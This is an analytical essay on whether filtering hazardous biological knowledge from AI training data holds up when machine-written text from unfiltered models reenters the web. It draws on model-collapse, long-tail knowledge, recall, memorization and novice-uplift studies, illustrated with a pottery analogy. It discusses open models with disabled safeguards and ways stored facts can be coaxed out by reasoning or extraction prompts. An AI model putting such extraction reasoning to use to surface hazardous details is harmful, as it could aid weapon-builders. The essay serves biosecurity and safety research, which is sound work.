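Le doesn't discuss data filtering, so applying the chain to it is an extrapolation, and the following numbers are illustrative. Let s be 0.6. If a line of models starts with all the facts and gets no fresh supply, 0.6⁵, or about 8%, of them remain after five copies. An unfiltered line with f = 0.4 instead settles at 0.4 / 0.64, or 62.5%, and stays there. If a filtered model, for which f is zero on hazardous subjects, then copies the unfiltered line once, it gets 0.6 × 62.5%, or 37.5%, which is almost five times what the line without fresh supply has left after five copies.

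The next filtered model can also learn from current unfiltered models, so it gets 37.5% again. If it could learn only from its filtered predecessor, it would get 22.5%.

The last copy has to pass through web cleaning and a hazard filter, so its fidelity should be well below that of copying between unfiltered models. If s is 0.05 for that step alone, the same formula gives a more reassuring estimate, with the filtered model getting only about 3% of the facts. Either way, the protection depends on how much gets through in one copy rather than on the number of generations.

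### Two thousand invented facts

Le also tested the chain on facts instead of words. The facts were the home cities of 2,000 fictional people, so OPT-125m couldn't have learned them beforehand. Each person lived in one of 50 cities, and the fresh text stated where people lived in 16 phrasings. It mentioned the 200 most prominent people hundreds of times per generation and the 1,000 most obscure about once each. Le then checked which city the model gave the highest probability for each person. A random guess would be right 2% of the time.

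In the runs where nobody moved and 30% of the text was fresh, models that restarted from Meta's pretrained weights at every generation averaged 0.19 accuracy over generations six to ten. On fully fresh data, accuracy was 0.55. When each generation instead continued from the previous one's weights, accuracy reached 0.65.

The first two numbers support the reassuring view that machine-written text loses rare knowledge. When model output replaced 70% of the fresh text, the models knew about two-thirds less than they otherwise would have. Some of that loss comes from having less fresh text, so it doesn't alone measure how faithfully model output preserves knowledge.

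The 0.65 should worry developers of filtered models more. Models that inherit weights add each generation's facts to those they already hold. If a developer builds each filtered model on the weights of the last, stray exposures to a hazardous fact could add up over several releases, even if no single release's training data contains enough of them. It's unclear how often developers reuse weights this way. Vu and colleagues describe starting from the previous version's weights as the general practice, while Schaeffer and colleagues knew of no frontier model trained that way. In Le's test on research abstracts, however, inheriting weights made the models worse at predicting rare words.

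### How much the first copy loses

People who think machine-written text loses hazardous detail can reply that much of the loss happens in the first copy. OPT's text lost 41% of its rare-word coverage over ten generations. The first generation accounted for 25 of those percentage points, slightly more than the 22 expected from chance alone.

This affects any estimate of s. The chain applies the same fidelity to every copy, and spreading OPT's loss evenly over ten generations would give a fidelity of about 0.95 per copy, but the first copy kept only 0.75. Gerstgrasser and colleagues found the loss even more concentrated at the start in a model that generates the three-dimensional shapes of molecules. When generated data replaced real data, performance dropped sharply in the first generation trained on generated data and barely changed after that.

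Keeping the originals doesn't prevent every loss of detail, either. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained image models on an accumulating collection of faces, the generated faces still varied in major features such as gender, but they no longer seemed to include glasses or accessories. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) also notes that accumulating generated data leaves the final model worse than one trained only on real data. An unfiltered model that is still trained on the originals may be a poorer source of rare details than the opponents assume.

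A procedure that needs several rare details is also less likely to survive copying intact than a single detail is. If each detail independently had a 37.5% chance of surviving, all the details in a five-detail procedure would survive only 0.7% of the time.

These replies weaken the one-copy argument but do not defeat it. A loss of 25% in the first copy still leaves 75%, and none of these experiments measured how faithfully a large modern chatbot's answers reproduce hazardous details, or even comparably obscure technical ones.

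### Weak pages in large numbers

A middle view is easier to defend than either side's strongest claim. A typical machine-written page is unlikely to state a rare hazardous detail correctly, but machine-written text as a whole may still contain many correct statements of it. The number of correct statements is the number of pages multiplied by the share that state the detail correctly, so enough pages can make up for a small share.

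The number of pages is growing. Schaeffer and colleagues cite a February 2024 statement by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that the company was generating about 100 billion words a day. Most of those words presumably stayed in private chats, but Vu and colleagues cite research that found AI-generated text in up to 40% of the content on popular sites such as Quora, where people post answers to specific questions. As data accumulates, these answers remain alongside old human writing, so one posted in 2024 can enter every later training set, and a filter could miss it each time.

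At the survival rates in the earlier illustration, if one answer in a hundred gave the crucial detail correctly, it would take roughly 125,000 posted answers to put an average of one correct statement into the training data.

More machine-written text doesn't always carry more hazardous detail. If decoding removes a detail completely, generating more pages won't restore it. If a popular chatbot gets a temperature wrong, its users may post the same error thousands of times, leaving the few correct statements outnumbered. A developer can also improve the filter between training runs and run the new version over all the old pages.

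The middle view is therefore most worrying for details that many people have ordinary reasons to ask about. It's hard to imagine 125,000 public answers about a step that matters only to someone building a weapon, but much easier if the step is also routine in medicine or industry.

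## Is hazardous knowledge really rare knowledge?

Much of what a weapon-builder would need to know is also routine in medicine or industry, so people often write about it. The argument's second premise, that the specifics needed to use hazardous knowledge are tail knowledge, is therefore unlikely to hold for all of them. How many it holds for depends partly on which of three meanings of "rare" is used.

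### Three meanings of "rare"

A fact can be rare because few documents state it, like the cooling schedule for the village pottery's green glaze, or because models seldom write it. Facts that are rare in one sense are often rare in the other, but not always. If thousands of people ask chatbots about the glaze, a schedule from two documents may appear in many answers. Conversely, a hazardous fact from a thousand documents may hardly ever appear if developers train their models to refuse the subject, though it could reappear once someone removes the refusals. A third kind of rare knowledge is what nobody has written down, such as how a potter can tell by touch that a bowl is dry enough to fire.

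The reassuring argument holds only if hazardous details are rare in both documents and model output. There is little reason to expect machine-written text to lose a detail that many documents state. It also keeps a detail that few documents state if models write it often.

Unwritten skill doesn't support the argument that machine-written text loses hazardous knowledge, because human-written pages lack that skill too. If it were the only obstacle to building a weapon, removing scientific papers from the training data would achieve little, and it would hardly matter whether chatbot answers in the data repeated what the papers said.

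### Evidence that the details are rare

As mentioned earlier, O'Brien and colleagues suspect that precise scientific knowledge comes from a small subset of training documents. This is the idea closest to the second premise. They contrast this knowledge with propensities, such as a readiness to write insults, which need no precise facts. The hypothesis fits their results, but they did not test it directly.

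The experiment gives only a rough idea of the subset's size. The knowledge behind the fill-in score must have come largely from the roughly 35 million documents that the strong filter removed. But a particular fact may appear in only two documents even when millions cover its subject. Because the filter removed the whole subject at once, the experiment can't show how many documents stated any one answer.

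There is better evidence that models are less likely to know facts that few documents state. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted the training documents that mentioned both the subject of a trivia question and its answer, such as Dante and Florence. BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were around ten such documents, and more than 55% when there were around 10,000. The questions about rare facts don't seem to have been harder in themselves, since on a second set of questions, people who had the background text did best on the rarest facts.

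To test whether the documents caused the difference, the team trained a smaller model twice, once on a full web collection and once without the documents relevant to a sample of questions. Removing the documents sharply reduced accuracy on questions that had many of them. On questions with few, both models did badly. The team also found that mostly the same facts were rare in five large text collections, with rank correlations between 0.87 and 0.97. Collecting more text of the same kind is therefore unlikely to make a rare fact common.

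These results support the premise less strongly than they first appear to. When Kandpal and colleagues checked 300 of the counted documents by hand, only a third contained enough information to answer the question. A question with ten relevant documents may therefore have only three or four that state the fact, yet BLOOM still answered a quarter of such questions correctly. The answers were also mostly names and places, which may be easier to learn than a temperature that makes sense only as part of a procedure.

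Models have also improved a great deal since then. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, reports that by early 2025 OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Scientific papers often leave out troubleshooting advice, so the number of documents that state something is probably a weaker guide to what current models can answer than it was for BLOOM.

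### Groundwork and famous results

Other hazardous knowledge is not rare. Anyone working with a dangerous microbe would need to know how to grow cells, keep equipment sterile and copy DNA, all of which biology students learn from textbooks and course notes. Machine-written text should retain these basics well, because common facts are the ones that copying preserves.

WMDP-Bio, the multiple-choice test that O'Brien and colleagues used, covers both common and specialized knowledge. Its six categories range from the history of biological weapons to laboratory methods, and the paper includes sample questions for most of them. The "Bioweapons & Bioterrorism" sample asks about general characteristics that a policy report or history book might discuss, and the "Viral Vector Research" sample asks for a basic fact about tools that gene therapists use. The "Dual-use Virology" sample is much more specific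 and asks about the findings of a particular kind of influenza experiment. The "Enhanced Potential Pandemic Pathogens" sample asks for the most likely cause of an outcome, and a reader might infer that cause from general biochemistry without having seen the answer.

One sample per category can't show what share of WMDP-Bio tests rare knowledge. Researchers could find out by applying Kandpal and colleagues' method to the test's answers, but nobody appears to have done so. Such a study would be useful because WMDP-Bio uses harmless proxy knowledge, so researchers could publish the counts.

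Even a specific finding with both peaceful and harmful uses may first appear in a single paper and then spread, as later papers cite it, review articles summarise it, and newspapers report it if it causes a controversy. These restatements tend to keep the result and drop the method. In the pottery example, a hundred news stories might report that the village has revived its famous green glaze, while only two documents give the cooling schedule. A filtered model could easily learn from chatbot answers that the glaze exists and that cooling matters without learning the temperatures.

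### One rare detail may be enough, or unnecessary

The reassuring argument can hold even if much of a hazardous procedure is common knowledge, because it requires only one rare detail that the procedure can't work without. If every part is necessary, the chance that all of them reach a filtered model is no higher than the chance that the least likely part does.

Their opponents can answer that such details often have substitutes. Suppose the village's cooling schedule has a 5% chance of reaching the filtered model, but any of ten equally obscure schedules would produce an acceptable green. If each gets through independently, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. (These numbers are invented.)

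People may also be able to work out the missing detail. A potter who understands how cooling affects glazes can find a good cooling schedule by firing a row of test tiles, without reading either document. When people can recover a rare fact through common knowledge and testing, its absence from machine-written text offers little protection.

It is less clear that a filtered model could do the same by reasoning. The PleIAs model described earlier was much less accurate on subjects outside its training set, which suggests small models don't fill such gaps well. No published study appears to have tested whether a large filtered model can reconstruct removed details from common facts, and this may be the most important unknown about the second premise.

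### Skill that nobody has written down

Biosecurity researchers often call unwritten know-how tacit knowledge. *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) divides it into three kinds. Somatic knowledge is muscle memory and other bodily skills. Communal knowledge belongs to a group whose members each know part of what the work requires. Weak tacit knowledge is expert judgment that is hard to find, though someone could put it into words or already has.

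Scientists could write down weak tacit knowledge but habitually don't. *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026) describes the small decisions and troubleshooting steps that never reach the methods section of a paper. If a scientist explains one of these steps on a forum, it becomes ordinary tail knowledge. A chatbot could have the same effect if a user describes a failed experiment, the model suggests a cause, and the user posts the exchange after the suggestion works. Contrary to the reassuring argument, machine-written text would then contain a detail that the published papers lack.

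Technology such as video can also make physical skills easier to pass on. Revill and Jefferson (2023) argue that information and communications technology has partly eroded some aspects of tacit knowledge.

Researchers disagree about how much protection is left. Jia and colleagues at SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, think that people overrate it. They estimate that a beginner can learn manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without, and can learn to follow a whole procedure reliably in weeks to months, but needs years to learn to diagnose a failure that no document describes. They accept that the need for this last skill is a barrier, but argue that the simplest routes to misuse don't require it. They base their argument on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience, but an experiment with actual beginners suggests that people learn more slowly than they estimate.

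### What 153 beginners managed

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, spent eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. The team randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet without chatbots, and 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. Participants received goals but no instructions, and had to choose their own materials from an inventory.

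The three core tasks were growing cells, assembling DNA, and producing a virus that laboratories use to deliver genes. In the chatbot group, 5.2% completed all three, compared with 6.6% of the internet group, which was not a significant difference. The chatbot group did somewhat better at growing cells, with 68.8% succeeding compared with 55.3%, and got further through most of the procedures. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that chatbots made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62.

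The trial could easily have missed a real benefit. The team had planned for completion rates of about 19% and 40%, but so few people finished that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

The internet group's result is more informative about written knowledge than the comparison between the groups. These participants could read textbooks, papers and forums for eight weeks, and more than nine in ten still failed to finish. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any chatbot, perhaps because a video shows good technique. So plentiful human-written text was not enough for most beginners, and there is no reason to expect machine-written text to do better.

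Some of the failures, however, came from faulty plans rather than unskilled hands. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, went back to the chatbot group's transcripts and notebooks for the DNA task. Of the 60 people who requested materials, 27 used the wrong pieces of DNA in their final attempts, and another four used the wrong method. The other 29 had a workable plan, and 12 of them (41%) succeeded. The original analysis had suggested that most failures happened at the laboratory bench, because it counted 56 of the 60 as having requested the right materials and only 12 succeeded. But many participants had ordered several pieces of DNA and then used the wrong ones.

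About half of the participants who started this task therefore went wrong before hands-on skill could affect the result, often after getting bad advice from the chatbots. To give good advice, the chatbot had to analyse the particular DNA sequences that the trial supplied rather than recall a rare fact from an obscure paper, so this was mostly a failure of reasoning. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes. This makes chatbots more useful to the person asking, but a filtered model would learn little from such an answer posted online, because it fits only one set of sequences.

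No newer laboratory trial seems to have tested how much 2026 models help beginners. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that on computer-based tasks, beginners with access to models were 4.16 times as accurate as beginners with only the internet. The beginners with models also outperformed experts on three of the four tests that had an expert comparison. Information that is hard for a beginner to find by searching may therefore be easy to get from a model, whether the model recalls it or works it out.

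The two studies show that "hazardous knowledge" is too broad a category for a single claim about how rare it is. Neither study trained a model on chatbot answers, so neither measured what a filtered model would learn from machine-written text. The table applies the distinctions to pottery.

| Kind of knowledge | Pottery example | Does the second premise hold? |
|---|---|---|
| Groundwork | Potters fire glazed bowls in a kiln | No, many documents state it |
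| Publicised result | The village has revived its green glaze | Only for the details behind the result |
| Precise detail with no substitute | The one cooling schedule that works | Yes, if few documents state it |
| Detail that people can replace or work out | One of many schedules that work | It may be rare, but its loss protects little |
| Bodily skill | Feeling when a bowl is dry enough | No text carries it in full |

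The premise is therefore most convincing for exact details that few documents state and that nobody can easily replace or rediscover. Those details may matter most in a dangerous procedure, but there is no public count of them. Developers have to rely on the hazard filter to remove the groundwork, because copying text through chatbots won't remove much of it.

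## Do models lose rare facts or only leave them unsaid?

An exact detail from just two documents can still reach a filtered model if an unfiltered model has stored it and somebody asks that model for it. Most of the collapse experiments didn't test this, because nobody asked the models for particular facts. A rare fact may be missing from a model's output because the model never learned it or because nothing in the prompt called for it, and a direct question can elicit it only in the second case.

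### How a request changes the odds

A model's average output mixes answers to many different requests. The chance that a randomly chosen answer states a particular fact is

P(fact) = Σ P(request) × P(fact | request)

where the sum covers every request people make. The average can be tiny even if one unusual request nearly always brings out the fact.

Suppose people post 10,000 chatbot answers about green glazes (the numbers are invented). Of these, 9,950 answer general questions, and one in a thousand of them happens to give the village's cooling schedule correctly. The other 50 answer requests for that village's schedule by name, and 40% of them get it right. That makes about 10 correct statements from the general questions and 20 from the specific requests. Only 0.3% of all the answers give the correct schedule, so a random sample would suggest that chatbots have almost lost it. But two-thirds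 of the correct statements came from the specific requests, which were only 0.5% of the total.

The decoding settings that remove rare facts from general text can make those facts more likely to appear when the prompt names their subject. In the earlier example, a sampling temperature of 0.5 cut the probability of the village's firing temperature from 6% to about 0.4%. Suppose that naming the village in the prompt raises the initial probability to 60%, with 30% for the usual firing temperature and 2.5% for each of the four others. The same setting then increases the village's share to about 80%. But if the model never stored the fact, naming the village won't help, and the model will probably still give the usual firing temperature.

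### Stored facts and recalled facts

Ordinary tests don't distinguish a fact that a model lacks from one that it has stored but fails to produce. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) separates the two for 13 models. It uses "encoding" for storing a fact and "recall" for producing it when asked.

The team took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and wrote ten questions about each. One fact was that the bassist Bobby Paterson helped form the Scottish band Love and Money. For each fact, two questions tested encoding, four tested recall, and four were multiple-choice versions of the recall questions. Each model answered every question eight times with reasoning (writing out intermediate steps before the answer) and eight times without. A language model graded the answers, more than four million in total.

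To test encoding, the team gave the model the Wikipedia text up to the point where the answer appears. The model then had to continue the sentence or answer a question about it, with reasoning turned off so that it could not work the answer out. The recall questions came without the article. Two asked about the fact in the article's direction (who was the bassist?) and two in reverse (which band did he help form?). If g(q) is the share of gradable answers to question q that are correct, then

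encoded: g(q) > 0.5 for at least one of the two encoding questions

recalled: g(q) > 0.5 for all four recall questions

| Model | Encoded | Recalled without reasoning | Recalled only with reasoning | Encoded but not recalled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.1% | 72.2% | 14.9% | 10.9% |
| GPT-5 | 95.3% | 61.6% | 21.5% | 12.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 95.6% | 65.7% | 10.3% | 19.6% |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion parameters | 76.4% | 36.2% | 8.6% | 31.6% |
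| Gemma 3, 4 billion parameters | 42.9% | 10.4% | 3.6% | 28.9% |

GPT-5 and the Gemini 3 models had encoded 95% to 98% of the facts, but without reasoning they failed to recall roughly a quarter to a third of them. Small models do lack many of the facts. The smallest Gemma 3, with one billion parameters, had failed to encode 85%. This matters for the collapse experiments described earlier because most of them used even smaller models.

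These recall figures understate what a determined person could get. A fact counts as recalled only if the model passes all four questions, whereas someone posting on a forum needs only one good answer. Without reasoning, GPT-5 passed both questions in the article's direction for 82.9% of the facts it had encoded, and both reverse questions for 74%. None of the 104 comparisons between phrasing close to the article's and everyday phrasing showed a significant effect. So a potter who wants the cooling schedule needs to know that the glaze exists, but not how the original document worded it.

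### Rare facts and reasoning

Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the least-viewed fifth of the Wikipedia pages with facts from the most-viewed fifth. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 94.5% of the rare facts and 99.5% of the popular ones. Without reasoning, it recalled 63.3% of the encoded rare facts and 84.6% of the encoded popular ones. In other leading models, the recall gap often exceeded 25 percentage points.

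Reasoning narrowed the recall gap between rare and popular facts, adding 20.1 percentage points to Gemini 3 Pro's recall of encoded rare facts and 11.3 points to its recall of encoded popular ones. The model could produce about 60% of all the rare facts without reasoning and about 79% with it, calculated by multiplying the encoding rate by the recall rate.

The extra text seems to help mainly by letting models retrieve stored facts. With it, models trained to reason recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that they had encoded but couldn't recall directly, and no more than 20% of those they hadn't encoded. Models without that training gained less when told to think step by step, and the Gemma 3 models became less consistent.

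In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) used Gemini 2.5 Flash to test two explanations for why reasoning might help with a question as simple as who played bass. First, they replaced the model's reasoning with "Let me think." repeated to the same length. With this filler, the model answered 26.2% of a set of difficult factual questions correctly, compared with 20.6% without reasoning, so the extra computation helps even when the words carry no information. Second, they extracted related facts from the reasoning, removed any statement that gave away the answer, and gave the model the rest as background. This helped more than filler of similar length. In one case, the model could name the tenth king of Nepal once it had the names of the first nine.

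The same process can also lead a model to a wrong answer. On those questions, 41.4% of answers were correct when every checkable fact in the reasoning was true, but only 26.4% were correct when at least one was false. Part of that difference exists because hard questions produce more errors in both the reasoning and the answers, but a smaller gap remained when the team compared answers to the same question.

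Recall may well keep improving. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) found that reasoning models don't by default reason as well as they can when recalling facts, and that further training can improve this. Developers have a commercial reason to provide that training, since customers want correct answers about rare harmless facts.

### Answers that never appear

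A model may store a fact yet never state it, however many times it is asked. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) put about 1,700 questions to three open models with seven to nine billion parameters, and sampled 1,000 answers to each question. The questions asked who someone was married to, who wrote a book, who made a product or which label released a record.

They defined knowledge as the ability to rank right answers above wrong ones. If the correct answer scores higher than the incorrect one in three out of four pairs, the model's knowledge of that fact is 0.75. They calculated this in two ways. External knowledge uses only the probabilities the model gives to its output, including the probability that it would call a proposed answer true. Internal knowledge uses a probe, a small classifier they trained to tell right answers from wrong ones by the model's internal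 activity. Internal knowledge was on average 40% higher than external knowledge, with the gap ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma.

One question asked which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine also called the B58. Gemma gave "BMW" a 76% probability and "Volvo" about 1%, and it never produced the reference answer, "Volvo Buses", in 1,000 attempts. The probe still ranked both correct answers above all the wrong ones. A common association had displaced the right one, much as a usual firing temperature might displace the village's.

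For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 answers were wrong. When the team added the correct answer to the list, the probe ranked it first for 9% of questions, even though the model had never produced it. Facts like these don't get into machine-written text, so they are no danger to a filtered model. This is the best evidence that questioning a model can miss facts it has stored, and it supports the reassuring view.

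The evidence depends partly on how well probes work. Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (2025), in *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?*, repeated an earlier experiment in which a probe classified statements as true or false. With the model OPT-6.7b, the probe averaged up to 71% accuracy on sentences built from templates but only about 64% on sentences the model had generated. The probe in *Inside-Out* should be less affected, because it was trained on answers from the same model it assessed. Only the claim that the model had stored the answer depends on the probe, since the failure to produce that answer in 1,000 attempts was counted directly.

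A bigger limitation is that Gekhman and colleagues tested only fairly small models, with no extended reasoning. In *Thinking to Recall*, they sampled 100 answers to each question from three larger models, with reasoning on and off. Reasoning consistently increased the share of questions answered correctly at least once, and in some cases almost doubled it. But one right answer among a hundred is useful only to someone who can recognise it. A potter can find the right firing schedule by testing the answers on tiles, but someone who copies an answer to a forum without checking it will usually copy a wrong one.

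### Facts outside Wikipedia

These results are weaker evidence about a detail found in only two obscure documents than the high encoding rates suggest. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* deliberately used facts that models were likely to have encoded, so that it could test small models too. It also measured rarity by page views, which count readers rather than documents. A model may have seen a rarely read Wikipedia article many times in training, because developers often include Wikipedia several times over, unlike an old workshop manual that gives a cooling schedule.

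*Blind Men and the Elephant* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) looked for less privileged facts in web pages that a quality filter had rejected, and found 1,094 questions on which sources disagree. For example, some pages give Mother Teresa's birthday as August 26, 1910, and others as August 27. The three best of the 32 models gave at least one documented answer and no wrong one for more than 97% of the questions. But even the best, Kimi K3, gave both answers for only 52.4%.

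If people ask about a step that has a common version and a rarer one, chatbot answers may therefore preserve only the common version. Models gave both answers more often when more pages supported the rarer one. Models also differed in what they left out, and for 81.2% of questions, at least one of the 32 models gave both answers. This fits Hodel and West's results on groups of models.

These facts weren't extremely rare, however. Pan and colleagues kept a question only if authoritative sources, such as Wikipedia, independently supported both answers. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) is a better test of more obscure facts, with 1,400 questions at seven levels of obscurity. Some of the hardest ask for a computer scientist's specialty and one real piece of supporting evidence, such as a paper, a system or a co-author. Even a model with 1.6 trillion parameters couldn't reliably answer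 these questions about scientists with 10 to 50 citations.

Across models, each tenfold increase in parameters raised accuracy by roughly the same number of percentage points. Newer models did no better than older ones of the same size. This fits the capacity limits described earlier, which better training methods have apparently not removed. The largest models do keep recalling more obscure facts, though. Li often asked new models about Hackergame, an annual hacking contest at a Chinese university. In May 2024, GPT-4o made up the names of its challenges. By February 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet could list nineteen real ones.

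Li's questions don't show whether a model lacked a fact or had stored it but couldn't recall it, so we can't tell how much of the failure better prompting could fix. The questions are also about people, institutions and places, not laboratory measurements. However, OpenAI's o3 did well on the virology troubleshooting questions mentioned earlier, although a model can answer some of those by reasoning from common knowledge.

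No published study appears to have measured encoding and recall separately for exact technical details that few documents state. Such a study would not be expensive, since Calderon and colleagues put the cost of a full test of one leading model at about $500. They built their test with an automated process that could be used on other collections of text. Researchers could apply that process to temperatures and quantities from little-cited papers in a harmless field, and count how many documents state each one.

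### Chat training and refusals

How much a user can get from a model also depends on its version. Developers usually start with a base model, which only continues text, and then train it to follow instructions and hold conversations. Khalil and Mourad found in *The Instruction Tax on Factual Recall* (2026) that this second step can make stored facts harder to reach.

They asked both versions of several models for the areas of 100 places and took the most frequent of 8 to 12 sampled answers. The base version of the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 was right for 88% of the places, compared with 59% for the chat version. Giving the chat version the same kind of prompt as the base version didn't help (58%), so the loss came from changes to the weights. At least one sampled answer was correct for 95% of the places with the base version and 69% with the chat version. For the older Gemma 2 of the same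 size, the figures were 82% and 77%, so chat training doesn't always cause such a large loss.

Since people mostly post answers from chat versions, the text they post may contain fewer rare facts than the underlying models store. Refusals remove more of these facts, and Li reports that they can lower the share of questions a model answers correctly by tens of percentage points, even on a test of harmless facts. The public chatbots with the strongest recall should therefore add few rare facts about hazardous subjects to posted text. Casper and colleagues counted thousands of open models with disabled safeguards. These models don't refuse, but they are often smaller than the leading chatbots, so they may have stored fewer rare facts.

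### From a stored fact to a posted one

Even if a model can recall a rare detail, that detail reaches a filtered model's training data only if someone wants it, gets it from a model that doesn't refuse, and posts it where a crawler will find it. This is much more likely for details that also have ordinary uses.

Suppose that over several years 100,000 people ask chatbots for one technical detail that a developer wants to keep out of a filtered model. Half get a refusal. Of the other 50,000, 60% get the right answer, and one in 50 of those people posts it. (These numbers are invented, though 60% is about Gemini 3 Pro's rate for rare Wikipedia facts without reasoning.) The resulting 600 correct posts would add an average of 0.48 correct statements to the training data at the survival rates in the earlier illustration.

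Perfect recall would raise this figure only to 0.8. If one person in 500 posted the answer instead of one in 50, it would fall to about 0.05. So for details that models recall this well, the filtered model's protection comes mainly from people not posting them and from the filter catching what they do post.

For details as obscure as those in Li's hardest questions, recall could matter much more. If only 5% of the answers were right, the average would fall from 0.48 to 0.04, and most of the posts that got through would contain errors. That would be substantial protection, but it would weaken as larger models stored more rare facts. It also depends on people needing the model to recall the detail. Someone who uses a chatbot with a search tool, or pastes in an obscure paper and posts the summary, can put the detail into machine-written text even if the model never stored it.

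## How often do models repeat technical passages word for word?

A model can also pass on a rare detail by repeating the whole passage that contains it. When a model has memorized a passage, the opening words make the passage's next word the most likely one, even if that word is rare elsewhere. Suppose a model has memorized the page with the village pottery's cooling schedule. Once it has written the first two sentences, it may give the temperature in that schedule a 95% probability, and decoding settings that favour likely tokens will help preserve the number.

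Models could therefore avoid much of the loss described so far by copying text word for word. How much this matters depends on how often models copy technical text and how easily developers can catch the copies.

### Measuring memorization

The usual test takes 100 tokens from a training document and splits them in half. Researchers give the model the first 50 tokens and check whether it continues with the other 50. In the simplest version, the model always writes its likeliest next token, and only an exact match counts. Because chatbots normally choose tokens with some randomness, a newer version calculates the probability of the exact continuation:

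p = P(x₅₁ | x₁…x₅₀) × P(x₅₂ | x₁…x₅₁) × … × P(x₁₀₀ | x₁…x₉₉)

Each factor is the probability that the model assigns to the true next token, given all the true tokens before it. A single pass through the model yields all 50 factors, without sampling thousands of answers. The product is usually tiny. Even if every token has a 90% probability, the whole continuation has a probability of 0.9^50, or about 0.5%.

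In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) count a passage as memorized if p, the chance that a prompt produces an exact copy, is at least 0.1%. Reaching that threshold takes a typical probability of about 87% per token. To check the threshold, they tested models on books published after the models were trained. In one new novel, no continuation had even a one-in-a-quadrillion chance of being generated exactly, apart from the copyright notice and some popular quotations.

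Shorter matches are weaker evidence of memorization. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, tested an open model, OLMo 2 32B, on 5,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data and 5,000 from articles dated after its training data ended. When the continuation was 10 tokens long, the model completed 7.54% of the training passages exactly and 1.84% of the later ones. With 50 tokens, the rates were 0.74% and at most 0.04%.

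A model may also have memorized text that it will practically never write. In the same paper, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B gave 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code* a higher probability than it gave any original passage in a newer book by the same author. But only 12.3% of the novel was text that the model would almost certainly reproduce word for word within 100,000 attempts. The lower figure is the one that matters for a filtered model, and even that assumes far more attempts than a normal user would make.

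The value of p also doesn't show which tokens the model gave a low probability. Suppose a model gives 49 tokens in the pottery passage a probability of 100% but gives the village's temperature only 6%. Then p is 6%, which is 60 times the threshold, yet 94% of the model's attempts would get that crucial number wrong.

### Most books, and a few exceptions

In the 2025 study, Cooper and colleagues applied this test to 200 books and 14 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. They moved the 100-token window forward ten characters at a time to find every memorized stretch. Most of the models had memorized little or nothing of most of the books.

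Averages hid large differences between books, however. Llama 3.1 70B had memorized only about 0.6% of passages from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 books that was part of its training data. But it had memorized almost all of *1984* and the first Harry Potter book. When researchers gave it the opening "Mr. and Mrs. D", supplied the chapter headings and used beam search, it produced a nearly exact copy of the 304-page Harry Potter book. No model yielded as much as 0.4% of the text of *Sandman Slim*, another novel in the collection.

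The team could extract more text with longer prompts. Prompts of 50 tokens yielded about 12.5% of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* from Llama 3.1 70B, and prompts of 800 tokens yielded nearly 80%. A person who pastes several pages of an obscure manual into a chatbot might therefore get the next page word for word, but that person probably already has the manual and could post it without the chatbot.

### What ordinary requests bring out

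In *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models*, Aerni, Rando and colleagues (2024) measured how much chatbots copy when users aren't trying to extract memorized text. They gave chatbots from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google about 3,700 everyday writing tasks and searched for matching passages in ten terabytes of web text, which they used in place of the companies' undisclosed training data. Depending on the model, 7% to 15% of the output was in strings of at least 50 characters that also appeared in the web text. For encyclopedia articles, the task most like a technical question, the average was over 27%.

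Fifty characters is about nine words, so many of these matches were stock phrases. About 2.5% of outputs contained a 100-character match, and about 0.01% contained a 1,000-character match. A 100-character match could include a temperature and a time, but not a complete procedure.

The models copied more than people who wrote on the same subjects. At least half of the human texts of each type contained no 50-character match, while the median text from some models was as much as 7.5% copied. Film reviews were a partial exception, because some of the human reviewers had plagiarized. Memorization seems to explain part of the difference, because the chatbots copied almost twice as much in news articles about events from before their training ended as in articles about later events.

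Those were 2024 models, and the team could search only a substitute for their training data. In *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) used three models whose complete training data is public. They checked every output against that data and counted the outputs that copied at least 50 consecutive tokens from it.

| What the model received | Outputs with a copied run of 50 tokens or more |
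|---|---|
| An everyday sentence | 0.4% to 0.9% |
| A new sentence on subjects close to the training data | 1.4% to 2.8% |
| The first 50 tokens of a training document | 9.0% to 13.6% |
| Nothing | 1.9% to 41.4% |

The long copied passages were mostly software licences, code and templates that appear many times in the training data. After an academic sentence, the model often wrote an open-access licence notice instead of the contents of a paper. This supports the reassuring view that machine-written text loses rare, hazardous knowledge, since a licence notice contains no technical detail.

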